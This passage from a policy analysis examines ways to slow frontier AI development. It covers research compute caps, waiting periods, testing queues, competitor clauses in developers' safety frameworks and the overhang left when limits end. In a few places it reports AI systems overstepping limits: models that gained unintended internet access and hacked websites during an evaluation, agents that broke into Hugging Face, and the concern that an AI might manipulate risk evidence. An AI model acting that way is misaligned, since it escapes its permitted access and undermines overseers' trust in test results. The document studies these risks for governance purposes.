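The cap would most restrict companies with few customers. Suppose two companies each use 40 units of compute for research. The first uses another 160 units to serve customers, so it already complies with a 20 per cent cap. The second uses only 10 units to serve customers, so it could use only 2.5 units for research until it found more customers. The $1 billion test would exempt most small companies, but it would not help a new laboratory with wealthy investors and hardly any sales.

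Some established developers would have to change a lot too. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports that one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 per cent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, which suggests that the company could sell much of the compute it moved out of research. But Gan also cites a warning in the same filing that leased or dedicated equipment may not suit the company if its needs change.

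The effect of a fall in demand also depends on whether the cap counts idle chips. Suppose a developer owns 100 units of compute, with 80 serving customers and 20 in research, and customer use falls to 60. Research can stay at 20 if the cap counts every chip the developer owns, but has to fall to 15 if it counts only chips in use.

Counting idle chips would therefore protect research from a slump in demand, but a developer could abuse the rule by keeping 40 units of obsolete chips switched off and claiming the right to 10 more units of research. SB 27 measures compute in operations. Since an idle chip performs none, it would presumably not count, and the cap would tighten when demand fell.

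Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose listing idle compute as a separate category, which would at least make it visible. Idle compute includes spare chips, equipment that is temporarily down and new racks that have not started work. In their example it is 7 per cent of a developer's compute. For a developer with 100 units in total, leaving out the idle 7 would lower a 20 per cent cap from 20 units to 18.6.

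### How much a cap slows research

Even if customers and research keep the same shares, a cap permits more research as the total grows. Gan gives a formula for the pace of progress that shows how much this matters:

Pace = research productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)

If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 per cent of its earlier level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same assumption, under which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

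In Gan's main scenario, half of all compute goes to research and total compute doubles every six months. AI advances in 18 months from automating programming to outperforming top experts. By the end, research is ten times as productive for the same compute because better models are doing it.

If a 20 per cent cap applies from the start, the pace of progress at any given capability and date falls to 63 per cent of what it would have been. But the developer keeps adding compute, so after about eight months it may use as much for research as it did before the cap. By then its models are also better at research. Progress is still slower than it would be without the cap, but the cap does not prevent it from accelerating.

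On this formula, a 20 per cent cap would stretch the 18 months to about 23½, and a 15 per cent cap to about 25½. Larsen and Dean expect a larger effect. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

Different assumptions explain much of the gap. In Larsen and Dean's example, the developer starts with 66 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, rather than Gan's 50 per cent, so a 15 per cent cap cuts more. With that starting share, Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months. Larsen's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, also expects research to respond more strongly to compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the group estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five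 times as fast, compared with about three times under Gan's square-root rule. With both changes, the formula gives a delay of almost eleven months.

A year is therefore plausible under the group's assumptions, but a regulator could not count on it. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

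Slower research also has a drawback. In Gan's model, part of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use, so spreading the same progress over more months increases that part. But the extra time also lets safety research reduce the danger, so the net effect depends on how fast safety knowledge grows.

Customers also lose if better models arrive later. Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research, and measures how much service customers lose in each case. In his main scenario, customers lose less if the compute comes from research once research uses more than about 64 per cent of all compute, even if customers could use all the compute freed when research ends. Gan estimates that the laboratory that devotes at least 73 per cent of its computing spending to things other than serving paying customers would be above that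 level.

### A fixed wait in a shorter cycle

A waiting period does not grow with a developer's business. Suppose for the moment that all research stops during the wait. The share of time lost is then:

Share lost = waiting days ÷ (waiting days + working days)

| Working days in each cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| 120 | 10% | 33% | 43% |
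| 60 | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 32% | 67% | 75% |

If a developer works for 300 days on each new model, a 60-day wait makes up 17 per cent of the cycle. If AI shortens the work to 60 days, the same wait makes up half of it. However fast the work becomes, the developer cannot complete more than about six cycles a year.

A waiting period becomes stricter in effect as progress speeds up, which slows the surge. This makes it more like unemployment insurance than the gold standard. It also doesn't depend on officials noticing the change and choosing the right response, which the Federal Reserve failed to do in the early 1930s.

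### Research continues with the previous model

In practice research would not stop, because developers could still use their older models. What a wait costs then depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes research s times as fast as the old one, the time lost is:

Time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, 60 days of work with the old model achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets research back by 10 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the same wait sets research back by 30 days.

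With the 20 per cent improvement, the 60-day wait lengthens a cycle with 300 days of work to 310 days. The added time is 3 per cent of the cycle, compared with 17 per cent if research stopped during the wait. A cycle with 60 days of work lengthens to 70 days, and the added time is 14 per cent of the cycle, compared with 50 per cent. The wait therefore still adds a larger share as cycles shorten. If cycles became shorter than the wait, the developer would have to work with models two or more generations old, and the wait would slow research more.

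Häggström's objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't account for this leak. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which he considers far too little. He notes that this total is generous to Anthropic because it assumes that nothing happens during the waits.

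Gould and Bostock include the leak in their estimates. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development, they find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. Each delay is more than twice as long as a single wait because a slower start also holds back later improvements. The delays are still small because the older AI model is only slightly behind the new one.

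Lifland estimates the effects on two earlier milestones. He assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Limit | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 84 days | Anthropic can no longer stop its AI | Häggström, assuming research stops |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | AI does all AI research | Lifland |
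| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 day wait | 2 months | AI does all AI research | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | 3½ to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent research cap | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

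The estimates for waits agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and Gould and Bostock used its model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all the estimates will be wrong.

They still count against Amodei's hopes for the policy. He had written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait provides about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, as he suggests. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed that developers do research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would leave a much larger gap between the model a developer has built and the one it may use for research.

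Delaying one stage of training would do even less. Lifland estimates that holding back a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A cap on research compute and a waiting period could offset each other's weaknesses. The cap cuts research immediately but lets it grow as the company grows, while the waiting period has little effect at first and more as AI takes over research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate the cap alone as equal to or slightly better than the waiting period alone, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

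SB 27 combines a cap on research compute with waiting periods when progress speeds up, but even some people who favour slowing down criticise the cap. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about limiting the fraction of compute used for research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks the situation is urgent. He writes that he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about the state implementing it badly or too aggressively.

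### Who counts the compute

A central bank could weigh its gold, but a developer subject to a research cap would have to decide which computing counts as research and how to add up work done on different chips. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count operations.

Suppose a developer has 50 chips of one type and 50 of another. The two types are equally useful for research, but the developer uses a method that counts twice as many operations for the second type. If it does all its research on the first type, research counts as 50 of 150 units, or 33 per cent, although it uses half the chips. Developers with a wider mix of chips can do this more easily, so the rule would also treat companies unequally.

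Safety work ought to be exempt, since the point of slowing down is to give safety researchers time to catch up, and SB 27 would let developers use new models for it during the wait. But as Gan notes, genuine safety research can also make models more capable. An exemption would also reward relabelling. Under a 20 per cent cap, a developer with spare chips that relabelled one unit of research as safety work could do 1.25 more units of research. The relabelled unit would no longer count against the cap, and counting it as other use would raise the amount of research allowed by a quarter of a unit.

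Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That closes much of the loophole, but it could discourage useful safety work that also makes models more capable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would instead make developers publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so a company that used the exemption for ordinary research would be giving its discoveries to competitors.

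Either approach needs reliable records. The web version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explains how developers could provide them through verified compute disclosures:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers.
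3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Some customer use counts as research too, because developers train models on what customers do. In the example, 19 per cent of compute serves customers, and 2 per cent of all compute both serves customers and produces training data.

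Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies try to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a developer reporting 20 per cent for research could be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than a 20 per cent cap allows. They also warn that companies could hide research on computers outside the system or misclassify it, sometimes without deliberately lying.

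Waiting periods need the same records. A regulator can easily find out when a developer released a model, but not whether its engineers have been using it for research on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that verified disclosures are necessary for almost any restriction on research inputs short of switching off the chips, including a delay before a company uses new models internally.

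Under SB 27, developers would report every month how they divide their compute, but independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the state itself would have no power to audit the reports. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a developer would have eight times as much compute to account for when verification begins as when the cap took effect.

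## Release rules with fixed testing times or clauses about competitors

Before a developer releases a new model to the public, testers have to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, which takes days or weeks. If models arrive faster than people can test them, developers have to either delay releases or test less thoroughly. Competition adds a separate pressure. OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Anthropic has made some of its promises depend on what its rivals do.

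### What governs a release

California and the EU largely leave the decision to release a model to its developer, but they require large developers to assess the risks and explain how they manage them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets both sets of duties. OpenAI runs automated tests before release and looks for severe risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. If OpenAI judges that the remaining risk is too high, it holds the model back until it has added enough safeguards.

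Government testing of AI models in the United States began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute access to major new models before and after release. Amodei now wants a law that covers testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

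The companies' own safety frameworks go into more detail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs sufficient safeguards before release. A "Critical" model needs them during development too. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it again before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rated the company's Astra model Critical for hacking. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

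The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the benefits of its models justify their risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy has no requirement that a model must meet before release. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also published frameworks.

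### A queue for tests

Suppose one team tests every new model and can finish 10 a month on average. Models arrive at random, some take longer to test than others, and the team takes them one at a time in order of arrival. The standard formula for such a queue is:

Average months from submission to result = 1 ÷ (models the team can test a month − models that arrive a month)

If 8 models arrive each month, the average time to a result is 1 ÷ 2, or half a month. If 9.5 arrive, it is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two months. A 19 per cent rise in arrivals therefore quadruples the average time to a result.

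| Models arriving a month | Average time to a result | Models waiting or under test | Share with no result after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 | 90% |

The time rises so steeply because testers need spare time to clear backlogs. At 8 models a month they are free a fifth of the time, so they can catch up after several models arrive together or one takes unusually long. At 9.5 they are free only a twentieth of the time, and each backlog lasts much longer. If more than 10 models arrive each month, the team never catches up. Spare testing time is a little like gold above the legal minimum, since losing some of it has little effect until hardly any is left.

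If the team keeps its tests as thorough as before, every release takes longer. The rule then becomes stricter as releases speed up, as a waiting period would, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

The team can also shorten its tests, which is tempting because a small cut removes a long delay. With 9.5 models arriving a month, cutting each test from 3 days to 2.6 would bring the average delay back to half a month. But to keep that average if arrivals rise to 16 a month, tests have to take about 1.7 days each, and at 32 a month less than a day. Tests become shallower almost in proportion to the number of models, which makes the rule procyclical because testers miss more dangers when more new models are reaching the public.

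A legal deadline could have the same effect. Suppose a legislature lets developers release a model if the testers have not responded after a month. If 8 models arrived each month, 14 per cent would be released before their tests were finished, and at 9.5 a month the share would be 61 per cent (assuming the team still completes the late tests). The deadline would protect developers from slow testers, but it would weaken the testing requirement most when the testers were busiest.

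### Whether tests have become shallower

In practice each company tests its own models and does not test them all equally deeply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, gives typical times:

- Comparing a new model with an older one on automated tests takes days, and is often enough for a small improvement.
- Testing for a specific dangerous skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results cause concern.
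- Simulating a whole attack, for example by comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who do not, takes so many resources that it may not be feasible for every model.

OpenAI similarly runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, but experts investigate further only if an internal safety group asks them to.

Reserving slow tests for big improvements saves time, but it can fail when releases become more frequent. A developer that used to release one large improvement a year might release twelve small ones, none of which looks big enough for a thorough test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy avoided this by counting the total change since the last full assessment. It required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows four-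 to fivefold, effective compute quadruples in about five months. At twice that pace, it would quadruple in two and a half months, so testing would become more frequent as progress sped up, though someone would still have to run the extra tests.

The clearest evidence of overloaded testers comes from Anthropic's experience before that change. Its first policy required an assessment every three months. According to Anthropic, this made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic reported that the extra days had improved the results. It then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That made each assessment more thorough, but more could change between assessments.

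In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. This fits the prediction based on the queue, but a company may also shorten tests because it has better tools or wants to beat a competitor to market.

In 2026, written reports also showed signs of falling behind. Since July, Anthropic has allowed its risk reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, because last-minute changes made a thorough report harder to finish. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. He estimates that a month of progress is worth about 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index. If progress became twice as fast, a report describing models as they stood 30 days earlier would miss about 3 points of progress.

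OpenAI has a similar timing rule. Every six months, it considers whether to update the safety report on its most capable models under EU law, but it treats an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a better model within a month. A company that released a better model every three weeks could always use this exception. Each new model would get its own report, but the reports on older models still in use could go out of date.

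Anthropic also missed a serious problem in its own testing. Mowshowitz notes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted a later review. This suggests the company was running more tests than anyone was checking, although a simple setup mistake could have gone unnoticed at a slower pace too.

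However, testing capacity can grow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was a system that could attack them at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. If automation let the team in the example test 20 models a month while 16 arrived, the average time to a result would fall to a quarter of a month, half of what it was when the team could test 10 and 8 arrived. But Anthropic's target covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and a trial with human novices still takes about as long as before. Anthropic also warns that as AI does more of the work behind risk assessments, people will have to consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

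There is reasonable evidence that testers have sometimes worked under too much time pressure, and weaker evidence that tests get less thorough whenever releases speed up.

### What the companies promise about competitors

OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025, and it soon drew criticism (Fortune 2025). The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support this.

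Anthropic has no clause of this kind, but since February 2026 some of its promises have depended on what competitors do. It previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever anyone else did. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its firmest promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

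| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor has a dangerous model and weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under the conditions above | Makes no promise to delay, but would strongly consider a pause |
| All relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk | Keeps its normal requirements | Will delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
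| It has a clear lead | Keeps its normal requirements | Will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, as long as the lead lasts |

Anthropic's promises are therefore weakest in a close race with at least one careless competitor, when customers and investors would press it hardest to keep up. Anthropic would still maintain its basic protections against misuse.

The companies' reasons deserve some weight. If a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, criminals can use it instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to admit these limits than to retain promises the company would not honour, but it warns that other companies may use the change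 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Whether these clauses loosen protection in a race

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer rules out the simplest downward spiral. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a competitor at 5. OpenAI could drop to 6. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But if a newcomer arrived at 2, both could drop to 3, so the least careful developer would set the level for everyone with such a clause.

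On paper, the clause is procyclical, because in a race more companies reach dangerous capabilities, which makes it more likely that at least one is careless. If each company has an independent 10 per cent chance of having weak safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three companies and 57 per cent with eight.

The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. Suppose ten developers loosen their safeguards in turn, and each raises the existing risk by 5 per cent. Each could call its contribution small, but together they would raise the risk by 63 per cent. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase and does not say when it would restore its safeguards if the competitor improved.

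Under a less noticed passage that may matter more in practice, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Because this is part of the group's normal procedure, a competitor's carelessness could influence the decision without a public announcement.

The law may limit how far OpenAI could relax its release rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no clause on competitors, and in it the company says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI also writes this framework and can change it, as long as it publishes and justifies material changes within 30 days.

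A careless developer can give other developers a reason to lower their safeguards, and they cannot make it raise its own. Other central banks faced similar pressure when the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy in 1928, although they were pushed to tighten their policies too.

But in 2026 both companies became more cautious as their models improved. In August OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios also reports that much of its research on Astra and hacking remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safeguards could keep up.

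These pauses are evidence against a simple prediction that companies will cut safety in a race, but they do not test the clauses themselves. According to Anthropic's current policy, there has not yet been a race in which careful developers pause while others go ahead without strong protections. OpenAI also had strong reasons to be cautious because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, although it said the new measures were not simply a reaction to that. Both companies paused voluntarily and could choose to resume.

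### Patel's proposal to release models before using them for research

A company that holds a model back from the public can still use it for research. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described a model for internal use only. Mowshowitz reports that this model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A strict release rule could therefore leave the public with older models while the developer uses its best model to build the next one.

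In December 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed requiring developers to make a model public before using it for their own AI research. Customers and outside researchers would then have access to any model being used to build its successor. Mowshowitz understands the motive but fears the incentives would be "too perverse".

For example, a developer with a model that is very good at hacking may be right to keep it private. Under Patel's rule, it would have to release the model or stop using it for research, while competitors with less dangerous models went ahead. It might then release the model despite the danger, or release it in name only, at a price almost nobody would pay.

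Patel's rule would slow research if the tests stayed thorough, but it would also give the developer another reason to press testers to shorten them. If a new model doubles the speed of research, 60 days of safety tests would set the developer back by 30 days, just as a 60-day waiting period would, and halving the testing time would halve the delay.

Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem because its length does not depend on when testing ends or whether the developer releases the model. A developer could spend the whole 60 days on tests without losing any further research time, and then keep a dangerous model private. The public would still not know what that model could do, whereas under Patel's rule they would at least have known that.

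## What happens when a common limit is lifted or abandoned

People who expect a limit to end will act before it does. Under the gold standard, they exchanged money for gold while the old price still held, which could make the limit end months or years sooner. Developers under an AI limit might improve their methods and buy chips so they could move quickly once the limit was gone.

### Why a fixed price can collapse early

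*Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) models a government that fixes the price of gold by trading from its own stockpile. If the price would otherwise rise, speculators know that the stockpile must eventually run out, so they buy all that is left before then. According to *Flood on Speculative Attacks*, a note on the origins of the theory, Paul Krugman visited the Federal Reserve soon after Salant and Henderson, who were economists there, had drafted their model, and he recognised that it also applied to fixed exchange rates. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a typical crisis in which reserves decline gradually until a sudden attack takes the rest, generally well before they would otherwise have run out.

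Suppose a central bank holds 50 units of gold, and the public holds 100 units of notes. The government prints 5 more units a year to cover a deficit. People do not want to hold more than 100, so each year they exchange the extra 5 for gold, which would run out after ten years. Without gold behind them, the notes will keep losing value, so people will want to hold notes worth only 80 units of gold.

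If everyone waited until the gold was gone, 100 units of notes would be worth 80 units of gold, so the price of gold would jump overnight from 1 to 1.25. Anyone who had bought the day before would make 25 per cent. People who foresee this buy earlier, which makes the gold run out earlier, and the same reasoning then applies to the new date. The table shows what happens if buyers take all the remaining gold at once.

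| Time of the run | Gold left | Notes left after the run | Price of gold after the run | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | 30 | 70 | 0.875 | −12.5% |
| After 6 years | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| After 8 years | 10 | 90 | 1.125 | 12.5% |
| Just before 10 years | Almost 0 | 100 | 1.25 | 25% |

A run after four years would leave people with fewer notes than they wanted, and the buyers would lose money. After six years, buyers would break even, and any later run would be profitable. So holders who see this coming take the last 20 units of gold after six years, four years before it would otherwise have run out, even if there is no bad news.

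The example assumes that a government keeps printing money and that holders can work out when its gold will run out. The central banks under attack in 1931 were mostly tightening credit, so the model better explains why their losses were sudden than why they began.

### How countries left gold

The gold standard took five years to collapse because each country had its own reserves and its own reasons to hold on.

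- **September 1931:** Britain left, and Sweden, Norway and Denmark followed within days. Japan left in December.
- **Spring 1933:** The United States left, although it still had a great deal of gold. President Roosevelt wanted prices to rise.
- **July 1933:** France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy and Poland agreed to keep their parities. They became known as the gold bloc.
- **March 1935:** Belgium devalued.
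- **Autumn 1936:** France devalued, and Switzerland and the Netherlands left within days of its decision.

Each departure put pressure on the countries that remained, as the run on the dollar in autumn 1931 had shown. Countries that had devalued could also sell their goods more cheaply abroad, which made it harder for the gold bloc to export.

France, unlike Britain, had an understanding with other governments when it left the gold standard. In the Tripartite Agreement of September 1936, Britain and the United States accepted the French devaluation, and all three governments said they would avoid devaluing to gain a trade advantage. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined that November. The treasuries also arranged to sell one another gold, at prices they could change with a day's notice. The agreement was a much looser commitment than a fixed gold parity, and it came after most countries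 had left on their own.

### Two outcomes that could each sustain themselves

Bernanke suggests that the collapse of 1931 was a jump from one Nash equilibrium to another. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. He compared the gold standard to a bank without deposit insurance, which can have two such equilibria, one in which every depositor stays and one in which every depositor runs.

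The world's gold could support two levels of money, a higher one in calm times and a lower one after a scare. Suppose that in calm times there are 4 units of money for each unit of the monetary base, 2 units of base for each unit of reserves, and 1.25 units of reserves for each unit of gold. Each unit of gold then supports 10 units of money (4 × 2 × 1.25). If a scare reduces the three ratios to 3, 1.6 and 1, each unit of gold supports only 4.8 units of money.

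In Krugman's model, an unsustainable policy determines when a country loses its parity. Bernanke raises the interesting possibility that a country with the same reserves might keep its parity or lose it, depending on what people believe. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how 1931 would have gone with calmer depositors.

A voluntary AI limit could also have two equilibria. Each developer might be willing to keep to it as long as the others did, but want to leave if it thought a rival was about to. A rumour of secret training could then start a rush to leave, much as a rumour about a bank can start a run. Reliable audits would help against false rumours, but if a rival really were training in secret, an audit would give everyone else a reason to leave.

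### What builds up under each limit

An overhang is progress that becomes possible while a limit holds and that developers can make quickly once the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much leading developers could increase their training compute if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A central bank's gold ran down while the price of gold stayed fixed. An overhang grows while a limit holds, but in both cases the gain from breaking the rule increases with time.

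Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project compare the overhangs that different limits would create and conclude that almost all proposals for slowing AI would create one.

| Limit | What builds up | What a developer can do when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better algorithms that it may not fully use | Train a much better model in its next large run |
| Research compute cap | Chips that serve customers or do other work | Move those chips back to research |
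| Waiting period | Finished models that it may not yet use for research | Use its newest model for research immediately |

Under a limit on pretraining loss, developers would still have a reason to look for better algorithms, which they could use once the limit ended. If algorithms improved sixfold during a year-long limit and the compute available for a training run grew four- to fivefold, the first run afterwards could use 24 to 30 times as much effective compute as the last run before the limit. Larsen and colleagues also warn that someone could leak or steal the unused algorithms, which would help other developers while the limit was still in place.

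A limit on pretraining loss would create a smaller overhang than a limit on all capabilities, because developers could keep improving models after pretraining. It would also slow progress less. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that at a fixed loss, the capabilities of models whose weights anyone can download rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

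In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, pacing caps capabilities research at 20 per cent of a developer's compute, down from 66 per cent. If the cap ended, the developer could move chips back to research and have 3.3 times as much compute for it. Research would then go about 1.8 times as fast if its pace follows the square root of compute, or 2.3 times as fast if it depends more strongly on compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes. Contracts with customers might delay the move.

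When a cap on compute use ends, a developer regains its speed but still has to do the research it missed. The danger is that it will own many more chips by then, so it may pass through the next stages of AI development faster than it would have without the cap. Lifland and colleagues call this unused compute "dry tinder". They worry most about a long international agreement, because more would build up, and have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

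Under a waiting period, the overhang is the gap between a developer's newest model and the best one it may use for research. If research is twice as fast with the newest model as with the best permitted one, ending the wait immediately doubles the speed of research. But a 60-day wait holds back only models finished in the past 60 days, so the overhang stays small unless progress is very fast. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues have suggested would hold back more.

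Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. This broader limit would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to monitor research as well as finished models.

### When catching up cancels the time gained

Some object that a limit creates an overhang, so that progress speeds up once the limit is lifted. Larsen and colleagues reply that even a temporary limit delays progress. The overhang makes the limit harmful only if faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. If governments keep the limit or lift it gradually, there may be no catch-up.

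Suppose AI normally advances one step a month. A limit stops it for 12 months, and then it advances two steps a month until it is back on its old trend.

| Step | Reached without the limit | Reached with the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| 12 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |

No step comes sooner than it would have without the limit. But getting from step 12 to step 24 now takes 6 months instead of 12. If the steps in between are the dangerous ones, people have had more time to prepare but have less time to study the systems they are worried about.

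Whether this is a good trade depends on when time is most useful. Lifland and colleagues care most about slowing down late, when the risks of going too fast are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. On that view, a year's delay now could be worth less than the six months lost later. If researchers can do most of the necessary work with current models, the limit helps even if development fully catches up after it is lifted.

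There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up in this way. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example of rapid growth following a pause caused by outside events. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

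AI Impacts suggests that temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other restrictions, as when strict guidelines replaced a 1974 ban on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. It also suggests that investors and skilled workers may leave a field that governments have restricted, and that demand for the field's inputs falls. Chips, for example, might improve more slowly if AI developers bought fewer of them.

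These reasons apply best to a long ban on AI progress and less to a research cap or a loss limit, under which companies would keep their customers and staff and go on buying chips. Naval arms control may be a counterexample. Treaties limited battleships from 1922 until the end of 1936, and the major powers then built warships very quickly. But they were also preparing for war, so the end of the treaties may explain little of the increase. The search makes a full catch-up look less likely, though it included no technology that could speed up its own development as AI can.

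### Who gains when one party leaves

Leaving gold generally helped the country that left and, on Bouscasse's evidence, did little harm to others. If every country left, every central bank could expand its money supply.

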